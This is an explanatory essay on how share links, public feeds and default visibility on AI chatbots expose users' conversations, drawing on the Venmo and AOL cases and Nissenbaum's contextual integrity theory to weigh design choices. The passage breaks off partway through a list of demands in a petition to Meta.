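# How sharing features and default visibility expose private AI conversations, and how to design and govern them

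## How a private chatbot conversation becomes public

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI, which let users share their conversations. Usually the user presses a "Share" button and gets a link to send to others. On Meta AI in 2025, sharing could also post a conversation to a feed that strangers browsed. Since then, conversations shared in these ways have reached many people the users never had in mind. The sharing features worked as built, and nobody broke into the companies' computers to get the conversations.

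### What the share button does

A chatbot conversation normally starts out stored in the user's account, where no other user can see it. When the owner presses "Share", the service makes a snapshot, a fixed copy of the conversation at that moment, and puts it on a separate web page whose address is the share link. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, describes Claude's button this way and adds that most competitors' buttons work the same way. The link opens only the copy, not the user's account or other chats.

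The contents of the copy depend on the service. On Anthropic's Claude, the snapshot includes every message sent before sharing, along with any "artifacts", the documents and small apps that Claude produced during the chat. According to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, the snapshot leaves out files the user attached, and it leaves out later messages unless the user refreshes it. On ChatGPT, uploaded files and images can appear in a shared conversation, though a user can also share a single answer, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Links from a company or school workspace may also include messages written after sharing.

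The service also has to decide who can open the page. An open link lets anyone with the address view the page without signing in. ChatGPT links from personal accounts are open, and OpenAI offers no way to limit them to particular people or set an expiry date. A restricted link opens only for named people or group members who have signed in. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* now describes this as Claude's default. The owner enters email addresses, and a forwarded invitation will not open for anyone else. Individual users can still choose an open link.

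The address of an open Claude link contains a long random string that a stranger cannot guess, so strangers reach the conversation when somebody publishes the address. Search engines use crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages and follow their links to other pages. If a share link appears in a forum post, a crawler may follow it, and the search engine may then index the conversation, or list it so that it can appear in search results. Web archives also crawl pages, but they save copies and can keep them after the originals are gone. A public feed inside the product shows users' posts, payments or conversations to strangers without requiring a link.

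Anthropic has twice said that Claude chats appeared in search results because people had posted the links where search engines could find them. That is plausible, but it leaves open who posted them. One user, identifiable from the text of a Claude conversation, told Forbes (2025) that they had never put the conversation online. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* acknowledges that a recipient can post a link as easily as its author can.

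### Exposure by design

A share link can expose a transcript to a stranger, as a break-in can, but it does so while working as designed, because the company built the page to open for anyone with the address. In a break-in, somebody gets past a control meant to stop them. When a company leaves a database open by mistake, it has failed to lock records it meant to protect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) accordingly treats the appearance of Claude chats in search results in July 2026 as an unintended public disclosure rather than a cyber-attack. Horne (2026) reported in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* that chats users had never shared stayed private.

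Whether leaks from sharing features count as breaches is open to dispute. In the second part of his two-part study *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026), a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, groups them with open databases as breaches because his concern is how much sensitive text providers keep in the first place. Someone whose CV has turned up on Google may well agree with him. But the distinction matters a good deal to the people who build the feature, because they have no intruder to shut out or bug to patch. They have to change the default, the wording, the rule about who can open the page, or the contents of the shared copy.

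A chat made public can also lead to a security breach. Mishcon de Reya cites reports, some of them unverified, that the Claude material included cryptocurrency wallet details, apartment access codes and API keys, which programs use as passwords to reach other services. Anyone who found a working key on a public page could use it to break into one of those services.

### Five recurring failures

Much the same mistakes lie behind the chatbot cases and two older ones, from a search engine and a payment app.

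1. A company releases records because it thinks they are anonymous. It has taken the names out, but what people wrote is enough to work out who some of them are. AOL, the American internet company, did this with its users' searches in 2006.
2. The product shows things to everyone unless the user changes a setting. Venmo, an American payment app, published people's payments on a feed this way.
3. Users misread the audience of a button. Some people on Meta AI appeared not to realise that "sharing" a chat meant posting it to a public feed.
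4. An open link travels. The author sends it to one person, who forwards it or posts it, and a crawler finds it.
5. Copies outlive removal. The author turns off the link, but an archive or another user has already saved the text.

A single case can combine several of these. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) attributes the Claude exposure to users who treat a public link as a private way to share. This mistake did harm because the links then spread. Google soon stopped returning the conversations for the search phrase that had exposed them, but Nolan found that many of the links still worked for anyone who had them, and copies were already circulating.

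Removing a page from Google's results leaves it on the web, and other search engines may still list it, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. Deleting the shared link does more, but anyone who has continued a shared ChatGPT conversation has a separate copy in their own account, which the original author cannot delete.

The figures in the table below count different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking. The AOL figure covers everything the company released. The lower ChatGPT figure, from Dataconomy's *ChatGPT conversations are showing up in Google search* (2025), counts the results of one Google search, and Google may not have indexed every shared chat. The Claude figure, from TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up*, also counts search results, and nobody knows how many people the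 chats belonged to.

| Date | Product | Route of exposure | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | AOL search | Release of search logs without names | About 20 million searches by some 650,000 people |
| 2018 | Venmo | Payments public by default | About 208 million payments |
| June 2025 | Meta AI | Public feed | No count from Axios or Horne |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT | Share links in search results | Nearly 4,500 (Dataconomy); almost 100,000 (Nolan) |
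| August 2025 | Grok | Share links in search results | About 370,000, in Grok's own answer to Christakis |
| September 2025 and July 2026 | Claude | Share links in search results | At least 200 in July 2026 (TechSpot) |

### Why a conversation gives away more than a search

Privacy experts cited in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) hold that giving data to a technology company is roughly as risky as it always was. Employees, governments, lawyers and criminals could get at the data before chatbots, and they still can. But people now hand over more of it, because chatbots encourage them to type complete thoughts.

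Christakis uses a headache to show how much more people may tell a chatbot than a search engine. Someone who searches for "symptoms headache nausea" has disclosed a worry. The same person writing to a chatbot might add that the headache has lasted three weeks, that they are terrified, that they haven't told their wife because her mother is ill, and that they can't afford a specialist until next month. Over many turns, such details can identify the writer even when no name is attached. OpenAI makes shared ChatGPT conversations anonymous by default, but any name the user typed into the chat stays visible. The digital-rights group EFF likens a single thread to a handwritten diary in what it can expose.

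Christakis probably goes too far in calling this a difference in kind from search. AOL's logs grouped each person's searches under a number, and someone who read one person's list in order could learn a great deal about that person's life. But the reader had to piece the story together, whereas a chatbot user has often written it out, including their reasons and feelings.

Shared chats are typically more sensitive than shared documents, according to Nolan, because people use chatbots to think aloud about work, health and legal problems. People who write a document in order to share it have a reader in mind and can cut what that reader should not see. Chatbot users decide to share afterwards, and they may be thinking only of the last answer. A user who wants a colleague to see a finished cover letter may also send the earlier messages about why they want to leave their job. Mishcon de Reya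 advises employers to warn staff that a Claude link may include everything that came before the item they meant to share.

Many shared chats contain nothing sensitive. The Claude conversations that became public in July 2026 included programming help and fake book reviews. This is hard to design for because people use the same button to share both kinds of chat, and the service copies them in the same way.

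### What the interface invites and what providers promise

The first part of Christakis's study, from March 2026, contrasts how these products feel to use with what their terms say. In February 2026, he collected the privacy policies, terms of use, help pages and on-screen notices of five consumer services: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. He compared what the providers tell their users but did not audit the companies' internal practices. He excluded Meta AI and business plans, which typically have stronger protections.

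The products are fluent and patient, they pick up where the user left off, and their tone resembles a counsellor's. As Christakis puts it in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, "The interface invites intimacy". But all five providers reserve the right for people to read conversations, for purposes such as safety checks, and none absolutely promises to keep the chats they review confidential. Only Gemini has a blunt warning telling users to leave out anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Google can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google and Anthropic detach reviewed chats from the user's account first, but names and other details in a conversation can still identify its author, as happened with AOL's release.

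Christakis concludes that every major provider uses conversations to train later models by default, although his own comparison shows that DeepSeek's public documents do not make its default clear. Users can opt out, but at OpenAI and at xAI, which makes Grok, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button still allows the company to train on that whole conversation.

Christakis also asked each of the five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other users. All five first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions, such as using placeholders in place of real data. As he acknowledges, chatbots do not reliably describe their makers' practices, so the test is evidence only of what users are told when they ask.

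According to the second part of the study, a chatbot conversation is legally an ordinary record and has none of the protection the same words would have in a doctor's or lawyer's office.

People who feel they are talking in confidence may well misjudge a share button too, but Christakis's study did not test this. He examined documents and screens. He calls the evidence on what users expect thin, and no large, nationally representative study has measured what they believe happens to a conversation after they press "send".

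His main remedy would not help in those cases either. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for topics such as health, in which the provider would not train on conversations and its staff could seldom read them. In May 2026, Meta launched a similar mode in WhatsApp, with chats that the company cannot read. Such a mode protects users from the provider, but it cannot protect a conversation that its owner has turned into a web page, because anyone who opens the page must be able to read it.

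Providers promise little about share links and are fairly open about this in their help pages. OpenAI does not intend search engines to index shared pages, but warns that this does not make a link private. Anthropic tells users to "treat a public link as public". But the option Claude users had chosen before July 2026 read "Anyone with a link", and Mishcon de Reya thinks a user could reasonably have taken that to mean only the people who received the link.

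## Mapping who should see what with contextual integrity

The owner of a shared chat may be glad that one person read it and dismayed that another did. Labels such as "private" and "public" are too coarse to capture that difference. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, built her privacy theory of contextual integrity around this difference. Under the theory, a practice respects privacy when information flows according to the norms of the context it came from.

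Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, since older theories of privacy offered few grounds for objecting to watching people who were already in view. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into spheres with their own rules, and argued that anyone who gathers or passes on information must follow the rules of the relevant sphere. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, distinguishes two kinds of rule in the theory. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may suitably reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution determine where the information may go afterwards. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about heavy drinking, but the doctor may not tell the patient's boss.

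In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) argues that privacy is a right to have information flow appropriately, not a right to control it or to keep it from other people. On this view, someone who sends a chat to the right person gives up no privacy, and a sharing feature is not in itself a threat.

### The five parameters of a flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which it passes on). For example, in Nissenbaum's wording, an American health privacy rule lets a health organisation disclose psychotherapy notes to the patient only with the psychiatrist's prior approval. The organisation is the sender, the patient is both subject and recipient,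 the notes are the type of information, and the psychiatrist's approval is the transmission principle.

Contextual integrity identifies senders and recipients by their roles. If a woman's brother-in-law is also her manager, what she may expect of him depends on the role in which he reads about her.

Transmission principles are the least familiar of the five. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) suggests finding them by completing the sentence "This information flow is fine if…". The answer might be that the subject consents, that the law requires it, or that the recipient tells nobody else. People often leave the condition unspoken. In the paper's example, someone tells a close friend about a miscarriage and assumes the friend will keep it private. The friend understands this without being told, but no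 such understanding limits who sees a web page that anyone can open.

Leaving out a parameter can hide a change in how information flows. Nissenbaum argues that a street camera changes the transmission principle even if, as its defenders may point out, any passer-by could have seen the same people, because people on camera cannot see who is watching them, as they could with a passer-by. The same reasoning applies to court records that move from a courthouse shelf to the web.

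### Judging a new practice

Nissenbaum's 2010 book has a nine-step procedure for deciding whether a new practice is acceptable, which Kumar and colleagues set out with questions for each step. In plain words, the person judging the practice should:

1. Describe it as a set of information flows.
2. Identify the types of information, the activities and their purposes, and the social context to which they belong.
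3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the norms already in force and note where the practice departs from them.
6. Make a first judgement: a departure counts provisionally as a violation.
7. Consider what the practice does to such things as freedom, fairness and the balance of power.
8. Consider what those effects mean for the purposes of the context.
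9. Recommend for or against the practice, or for a modified version.

A shorter version by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, gives three possible results for comparing a flow with the norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis stops. If it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), the analysis goes on to the effects on the people involved, then general moral and political principles, and finally the purposes of the context.

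A breach is therefore a reason to examine the practice more closely, and the practice may still be justified. For instance, doctors who report an infectious disease to health officials may override a patient's wishes, but doing so serves the purposes of medicine. Kumar and colleagues complain that researchers who study how people use technology mostly describe flows and norms, which is the first half of the procedure, and leave out the evaluation. A product team could easily do the same, since diagramming data flows is quicker than arguing about whether they are fair.

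### A miscarriage, an employer and a sister

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her miscarriage and how badly her partner has taken it. She says she thinks her manager is holding her sick leave against her, and asks for help with an email to HR. She then presses "Share" and sends the link to her sister, who has offered to look over the email.

The table covers the first four steps. It compares the flow the woman intended, to her sister, with five others. Some of these happen only if the product has a public feed or somebody passes on an open link.

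| Flow to | Sender | Transmission principle | What differs from the flow to her sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | The woman, as she types | The company's terms of use | Recipient and transmission principle |
| Her sister | The woman, by link | In confidence | Nothing |
| A stranger on a public feed | The woman, perhaps without realising it | Anyone may read it and repeat it | Recipient and transmission principle |
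| A search engine | The provider's website, which answers the crawler | The page opens for any visitor, and the engine may list it | Sender, recipient and transmission principle |
| An archive | The provider's website, which answers the crawler | The archive may keep its copy after she deletes the link | Sender, recipient and transmission principle |
| Her employer | A colleague who forwards the link, or a search engine | Nothing obliges the employer to keep it quiet or disregard it | Sender, recipient and transmission principle |

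Everyone in the table receives the same words about the same people. Rating the chat as sensitive would not help a designer decide whether the sister or the manager should see it, because it is equally sensitive in both cases. The type of information does change in one respect, because Nissenbaum defines types by context. The same chat is family news to the sister, but a medical history and a complaint about a manager to the employer.

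The link itself is harder to place among the parameters. If the woman had read the conversation aloud to her sister over the phone, the sender, recipient, subject and information would have been the same. Kumar and colleagues note that the theory has no agreed place for the medium, although some researchers treat it as part of the transmission principle. That works well for share links, because the woman is relying on her sister's discretion, while an open link lets anyone with the address read the conversation. This mismatch exists as soon as the service creates the link, even if nobody forwards it. A restricted link comes much closer to what the woman is relying on, though her sister could still copy out the text.

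The next step is to compare each flow with existing norms. Sisters commonly confide in each other about miscarriages and trouble at work, so the flow to the sister conforms and needs no further analysis. A stranger who scrolls past the story on a feed has no such relationship with the woman, and her employer would ordinarily hear about a miscarriage only if she chose to say so, so both of those flows breach existing norms. The search engine's listing does too, because it makes a family confidence available to anyone who types the right words. The flow to the provider is closer to a gap in the norms, since people have had little time to form customs about telling a company's software such things.

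A company might defend showing the chat in the feed by saying that other women who have had miscarriages would find it helpful. That benefit deserves serious weight, but so do the woman's position at work, her partner's distress, and her manager's power over her. People also confide in someone to get comfort and advice, and fear of exposure can get in the way. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which puts their own and other people's health at risk. Someone who feared a feed might likewise leave the manager out of the story and get worse advice about the email. The chat should therefore stay off the feed. The woman could still write an account for strangers that leaves out her partner and manager. Archives can justify keeping government pages and news reports as a public record, but that argument has little force for this conversation.

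The chat is also about the woman's partner and manager, who did not agree to share it, and she could not consent for them when she pressed "Share". Contextual integrity does not require her to get their permission before she talks to her sister, because people may ordinarily discuss their partners and bosses with their families. But posting the chat to a feed breaches the norms that protect her partner as well as those that protect her. Nissenbaum describes a similar case, in which someone is angry that a good friend has told others about their troubled marriage. The manager has a weaker claim to silence about how he treats his staff, but he still has an interest in not being accused in front of strangers on the basis of an account that only his employee has checked.

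### What ChatGPT users said in an experiment

The judgements in the example rest on assumptions about what people find acceptable. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested some related ones on 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. They wrote vignettes, or short scenarios, in which the participant's own ChatGPT conversations went to somebody else. Seven details varied at random:

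- the recipient
- the recipient's location
- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether anyone had asked for the participant's consent, or told them about the collection
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether identifying details had been removed

Each participant rated 30 vignettes on how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them. The 9,000 ratings on each scale let the researchers estimate the effect of each detail separately.

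Participants disliked most of what they read. On scales of 0 to 100, the average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Collecting the data without telling participants lowered appropriateness by about 4 points, compared with asking for consent in advance, and raised concern by about 2. Leaving identifying details in moved each rating by about 2 points in the same directions. Failing to anonymise the chats lowered appropriateness by 1.4 points, and its effect on concern narrowly missed statistical significance. (In their text, the researchers report that removing identifying details changed only concern, but their table has a significant effect on both ratings.)

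The recipient, purpose, location and type of conversation had no detectable effect on people's ratings. The ratings were about the same for an insurance company, a big technology company and a hospital, although Tran and colleagues had expected people to worry more about the two companies than about the hospital.

In a separate question, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Nearly half had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, and about a quarter had used it for mental health support.

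These results fit poorly with a theory in which recipients matter. Nissenbaum's 2019 article cites two earlier vignette studies, on other kinds of information, as evidence that people pay attention to all five parameters. Tran and colleagues detected an effect from only one, the transmission principle, in which they include consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the theory than it may first appear, mainly because its recipients did not include the general public or a relative, friend or employer. They were a big technology company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurance company, two kinds of university researcher and a charitable foundation. One of the purposes was "creating a public dataset for AI research", but the vignette still named one of these institutions as the recipient. Designers therefore cannot use the results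 to determine whether users treat sharing with a sister differently from sharing with a stranger on a feed.

Participants may also have thought that no outside institution should have their chats. All seven recipients would then breach the same norm, and the theory would predict similar ratings. This explanation fits the low averages, but it is post hoc, and the experiment did not test it.

The study also estimated some effects more precisely than others. Each recipient appeared in about a seventh of the vignettes, so the estimates for recipients have a margin of error of about ±2 points. This is precise enough to rule out large average differences between a hospital and an insurer, but not a difference as small as the one the researchers found for anonymity. They think they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have reported false ones.

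For designers of sharing features, the size of the effects matters more than which ones were significant. The safeguards made an unwelcome flow only slightly more acceptable. Even with consent requested, names removed and a hospital as the recipient, the model's predicted average appropriateness rating is about 41, still below the midpoint. Telling participants about the collection raised ratings about as much as asking for their consent, and the vignettes didn't specify whether they had agreed. The clearest lesson is that people object to information flows they don't know about.

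### Privacy as control and privacy as obscurity

Tran's results on consent fit an older theory at least as well. The legal philosopher Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves", in a passage Shmatikov quotes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. On the web, this has mostly come to mean notice and consent, where a company publishes its terms and the user accepts them or goes elsewhere. Control is attractive as a standard because it gives clear answers and lets one woman publish the story of her miscarriage while another tells nobody. It also lets a company answer complaints about a feed by pointing out that its users chose to share.

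Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer policies cannot fix notice and consent, because it depends on people understanding every relevant fact when they agree. In the example, the woman would have to foresee that her sister might post the link to a forum for advice, that a crawler might follow it there, and that an archive might keep the page. Her partner is worse off, because nobody offered him a choice. Nissenbaum would have each context limit what websites may collect and with whom they may share it. In her theory, consent is one transmission principle among many. It does not make every flow acceptable, and some flows are acceptable without it.

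Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman observe in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013) that much of what people put online is neither secret nor well known, and that people rely on its being hard to find or understand. How obscure this information is depends on whether a search turns it up, whether anything restricts access, whether it identifies the person, and whether an outsider can make sense of it.

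This explains the leaks of share links well. A conversation at an unguessable address is open to anyone but obscure, and it loses much of that obscurity when a search engine indexes it. People could reasonably feel exposed by Google even though their pages had been open all along. When Google stopped returning the Claude chats in 2026, many of the links still worked, so the chats became somewhat obscure again but not private. Conversations also have little protection of the fourth kind, because people explain their situations in full sentences, as the woman did.

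Obscurity is a good guide to how far a conversation is likely to travel, but not to who should read it. If the woman's sister and a hostile colleague have the same link, each can open the conversation with one click, so it is equally obscure to both. Only their relationships to the woman make the sister an appropriate reader and the colleague an inappropriate one. A designer can use contextual integrity to identify the wrong readers and obscurity to estimate how easily they will reach the conversation.

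### Unsettled norms and the pull of custom

Contextual integrity depends on norms, and chatbots may be too new to have any. Flemings and Annavaram (2026) write in *PrivacySim* that privacy norms for AI are still emerging, unlike those for social media and mobile apps. People also disagree about what a chatbot resembles. The 21 people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), all of whom had used chatbots for mental health support, described them as a cheaper and more accessible alternative to therapy. If a chatbot is like a therapist, its maker owes the user strict confidentiality. If it is like a search engine or a notebook, different norms apply, and contextual integrity has no rule for choosing between these comparisons.

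Nissenbaum has come to accept that many new practices have no obvious precursor, but replies that an evaluation does not need one. An analyst can map the flows and then directly consider the interests, values and purposes involved. The shorter procedure handles a gap in the norms the same way. The reply is sound, but without an established norm to start from, the evaluation depends entirely on weighing such things as autonomy, fairness and the benefits to other people. Nissenbaum does not rank these, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same feature.

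The problem is smaller for sharing features, though, because most recipients outside the provider are people or institutions whose relationship to the woman is familiar. Customs about what a chatbot company may do with a conversation are unsettled, but people had views about who should hear of a miscarriage long before chatbots existed.

A team that is unsure of its users' norms can ask them. Having a language model predict their answers is a poor substitute so far. Flemings and Annavaram gave nine models information about 1,000 participants from five studies, such as their attitudes to privacy and experience with AI, and asked the models to predict each person's answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the real answer, or came close enough on a 100-point scale, 40.4% of the time.

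Others object that the theory favours existing custom, which may be unjust. Kumar and colleagues discuss an argument by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte that privileged people have the most say in setting norms. Custom might, for instance, expect a woman to keep quiet about a miscarriage because her colleagues find it embarrassing. Nissenbaum concedes that the theory starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, because they usually represent a settled compromise between many interests. Nissenbaum allows that critics may call this naive, but says the evaluation can expose a custom that serves only the powerful. Kumar and colleagues likewise point to the later steps, where an analyst has to ask who is worse off. Those steps would support a woman's decision to speak openly about her miscarriage at work, but not a feed that disclosed it without her choosing to.

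The presumption also protects only weakly against slow change. A company could make sharing slightly more public each year without ever departing far from what its users had come to expect. If people grew used to reading strangers' chats on a feed, showing chats to strangers would no longer breach a norm, and the analysis would stop there under the procedure.

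## Choosing the default audience and deciding on public feeds

A sharing feature has two defaults. The default visibility is who can see a stored conversation if the user changes no setting, and the default audience is the one the product suggests when the user presses "Share". In 2025, Meta AI kept stored chats private, but its share button led to a public feed.

### Four possible audiences

The best argument for keeping conversations private by default is that the resulting mistakes are easy to fix. If a user meant to show a chat to a friend and the friend can't see it, the user can share it a minute later. But taking a private chat down from a public feed doesn't erase the memories or screenshots of people who have already read it. Most users probably also want privacy, since most participants in Tran and colleagues' experiment considered their chatbot conversations sensitive.

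Sharing with named people comes closest to how people confide in each other, but it takes some effort. The woman who wants her sister to check an email to HR has to know which address her sister uses, and her sister has to sign in, perhaps to a service she has never tried. If that is too much trouble, the woman may instead paste the whole chat into a message, which she cannot take back.

An open link works in any messaging app, and nobody needs an account to read it. A programmer can post one in reply to a forum question, and anyone with the same bug can read the answer. For the many chats that contain nothing sensitive, an open link is the most useful of the four options.

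The case for a public feed is that people learn from seeing what others do. When the Meta AI app launched, Connor Hayes, Meta's vice-president of product, said the idea was to demystify AI and show "people what they can do with it", according to *Meta’s ChatGPT competitor shows how your friends use AI*. Users could like, comment on or remix a shared exchange. The problem Hayes described is real, since newcomers facing an empty text box may not know what to type. Even the hostile review *Meta’s AI app is a nightmarish social feed* concluded from the posts that very few people know what to do with generative AI.

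Social products also grow when people see others using them. Without a feed, one person's use of a chatbot or a payment app is invisible to everyone else. A feed gives new users something to look at before they have made anything, and a friend's post advertises the product for free.

These are good reasons to publish some conversations, but not to publish them by default. A newcomer learns from the reusable part of a prompt, such as how to ask for a packing list or turn a photo into a cartoon. Personal details, such as those of a divorce, add little to the lesson and cause most of the harm. A company could teach the same things with examples from its staff or volunteers.

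### How strongly defaults hold

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies covering 73,675 participants. Each study compared people who would get an option unless they declined it with people who had to choose it. The average difference between the groups was 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). By the usual conversion, if half of people choose an option when they have to opt in, about 77% would end up with it if it were the default.

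The effects varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option. Defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Users could see a sharing default in either way. A user who sees "Public" already selected may assume that people normally use the product this way.

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) tested a privacy choice in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*. They asked people who had taken an online health survey whether the researchers could contact them about more surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be notified, compared with about 96% when they had to tick a box to avoid being notified. The two questions differed in wording as well as in the default, and the researchers found that both affected the responses.

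People might resist a default more when they have more to lose, and publishing a conversation about one's health is riskier than agreeing to another survey. But they can only resist a default they have noticed. In *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011) asked 200 Facebook users who they wanted to see their posts and photos, and compared the answers with the actual settings. The settings matched the answers only 37% of the time. When they didn't match, the settings almost always showed the content to more people than the user wanted.

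### An example with a million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, each with one conversation that the product could publish. Of these users, 100,000 would like strangers to read theirs and 900,000 would not. Suppose also that half of the people who dislike the default change it, which is probably an overestimate.

The table compares three designs, with all numbers invented for illustration. In the last one, conversations start out private, but another 20,000 people press the publishing button because they think it saves the chat or sends it to a friend.

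| Design | Published on purpose | Published by mistake or by default | Wanted to publish but did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public by default | 100,000 | 450,000 | 0 |
| Private by default, with a clear publishing button | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Private by default, with a button that some misread | 50,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Under the public default, the number of conversations made public against users' wishes depends heavily on how many people change the setting. If one in ten of those who dislike the default changes it, the number is 810,000. If nine in ten do, it is 90,000, still more than four times the number under the misread button.

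The private default also makes the feed duller, because 50,000 people who would have been glad to publish don't get around to it. They can still publish later, though, so a designer should accept many missed posts to prevent one exposure.

When people misread a button and publish by mistake, the errors can be rare among users but common in the public feed. The company can accurately report that 98% of its users have published nothing by mistake, even though more than a quarter of the feed's 70,000 conversations are mistakes. A reporter who scrolls through the feed for five minutes will find many of them.

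### Venmo's public payments

Venmo, PayPal's payment app, asks users to write a note with each payment. For years, it showed the note and both people's names, but not the amount, to anyone on the internet by default. A "global" feed in the app displayed strangers' payments as they happened.

This made some sense for a social product. Friends who split a bill could joke about it in the note, and other friends could see that they had been out together. But the person who writes the note also discloses something about the person who gets the money.

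*Public By Default* (2018), by the designer and privacy researcher Hang Do Thi Duc, showed how much a stranger could learn from public Venmo payments. Do Thi Duc used Venmo's public API, which let other programs fetch its data, to download the 207,984,218 public payments made in 2017, and then told the stories of a few users from their payment notes alone. One was selling cannabis in California, and a couple's payments recorded their quarrels and reconciliations. Each note revealed little by itself, but Venmo had grouped each person's notes under a name, with dates.

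The count of 208 million public payments doesn't show how many people minded. Most of the notes were presumably about things like pizza and rent, and some users knew about the feed and enjoyed it. *I Know What You Did on Venmo* (Tandon, Charnsethikul and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring the harm. The researchers trained software to recognise sensitive notes and ran it on 389 million public payments from an eight-year period. It flagged 41 million notes, or 10.5%, as revealing details such as a health condition, political leanings, or drug and alcohol use. These notes involved 8.5 million people, nearly 38% of the users in the data.

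The count by person is more worrying, since even if only one note in ten is sensitive, someone who makes payments for years will probably write or receive a sensitive note eventually. The figures may overstate the problem somewhat, because Venmo users like to joke and software cannot reliably tell a real drug purchase from a taxi fare labelled "drugs".

*We Found Joe Biden's Secret Venmo* describes how BuzzFeed News reporters found the president's account in May 2021, after a newspaper mentioned that he had sent money to his grandchildren on Venmo. The search took less than ten minutes and relied on friends lists. Venmo made these lists public and gave users no way to hide them, so someone who had made every payment private could still expose relatives and colleagues.

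Venmo soon let users hide their friends lists, and in July 2021 it removed the global feed but did not make payments private by default. Strangers could no longer browse a stream of payments, but they could still look up a person and read any payments that person had left public. Friends lists could still be exposed too. In March 2025, WIRED found that Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, had left his visible.

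Google had made a similar mistake with contacts in February 2010, when it launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. Buzz automatically made users follow the people they emailed and chatted with most, and showed those lists on users' public profiles unless they hid them. A stranger could learn who someone contacted most, which might matter a great deal to a journalist with a confidential source or a woman with an abusive former husband. Google replaced the automatic following with suggestions within days, and closed Buzz the next year. American regulators later took action over both Buzz and Venmo.

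### Meta AI's Discover feed

Meta launched its Meta AI app in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover. Unlike Venmo's payments, conversations appeared there only if users posted them, one prompt at a time. According to Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it's not a bug* (2025), a user who had asked a question could press a "share" button to open a preview of the post, then publish it from there.

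By June, reporters were finding conversations in the feed that hardly anyone would publish on purpose. X user Justine Moore had listed confessions of affairs, medical questions, legal problems and tax records among them. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) confirmed that similar posts turned up within minutes of signing in. One person had asked the chatbot for help meeting women, then tried to get it to delete their phone number. That request failed and also became public.

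Malwarebytes found a teacher's emails about an upcoming arbitration over a job loss. The chatbot had greeted the teacher by name and replied, "I appreciate your trust in sharing it with me." Anyone could read the exchange without logging in.

Many of the posts were easy to trace because people signed in to the app with their Instagram or Facebook accounts. 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* reports that linking the chats to real people was trivial in almost every case. It also quotes the journalist Katie Notopoulos, one of the reporters who found Biden's Venmo account, calling Discover the "saddest place on the internet".

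In response, a Meta spokesperson told WIRED that chats stayed private unless users went through a multistep process to post them. That was true, so the explanation that fits Venmo doesn't apply here. But the fact that users pressed the buttons doesn't show that they knew what the buttons did. The process was also short, taking "just two clicks" according to the review that called the feed nightmarish.

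According to Android Authority, many people thought "Share" would save the conversation privately, despite a small disclaimer. Others may have expected to choose a recipient, because sharing on ChatGPT and Gemini produced a link to send to somebody, and the share button in most phone apps opens a menu of contacts and other apps. On Meta AI, "Share" led to a public post.

Nobody has published a count of accidental posts. Reporters inferred from the content that posts were accidental, and a few of the stranger ones may have been jokes or bids for attention. It is hard to think of a similar explanation for the teacher's emails. There is strong evidence that some people misread the button, but only weak evidence of how many.

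The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition from the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, challenged Meta's claim that users knew they were posting publicly. By July, more than 10,000 people had signed. The Mozilla Foundation made four demands:

- clear visual signs that a prompt and its answer are about to become public
- plainer wording, both at the moment of sharing and wherever the post appears
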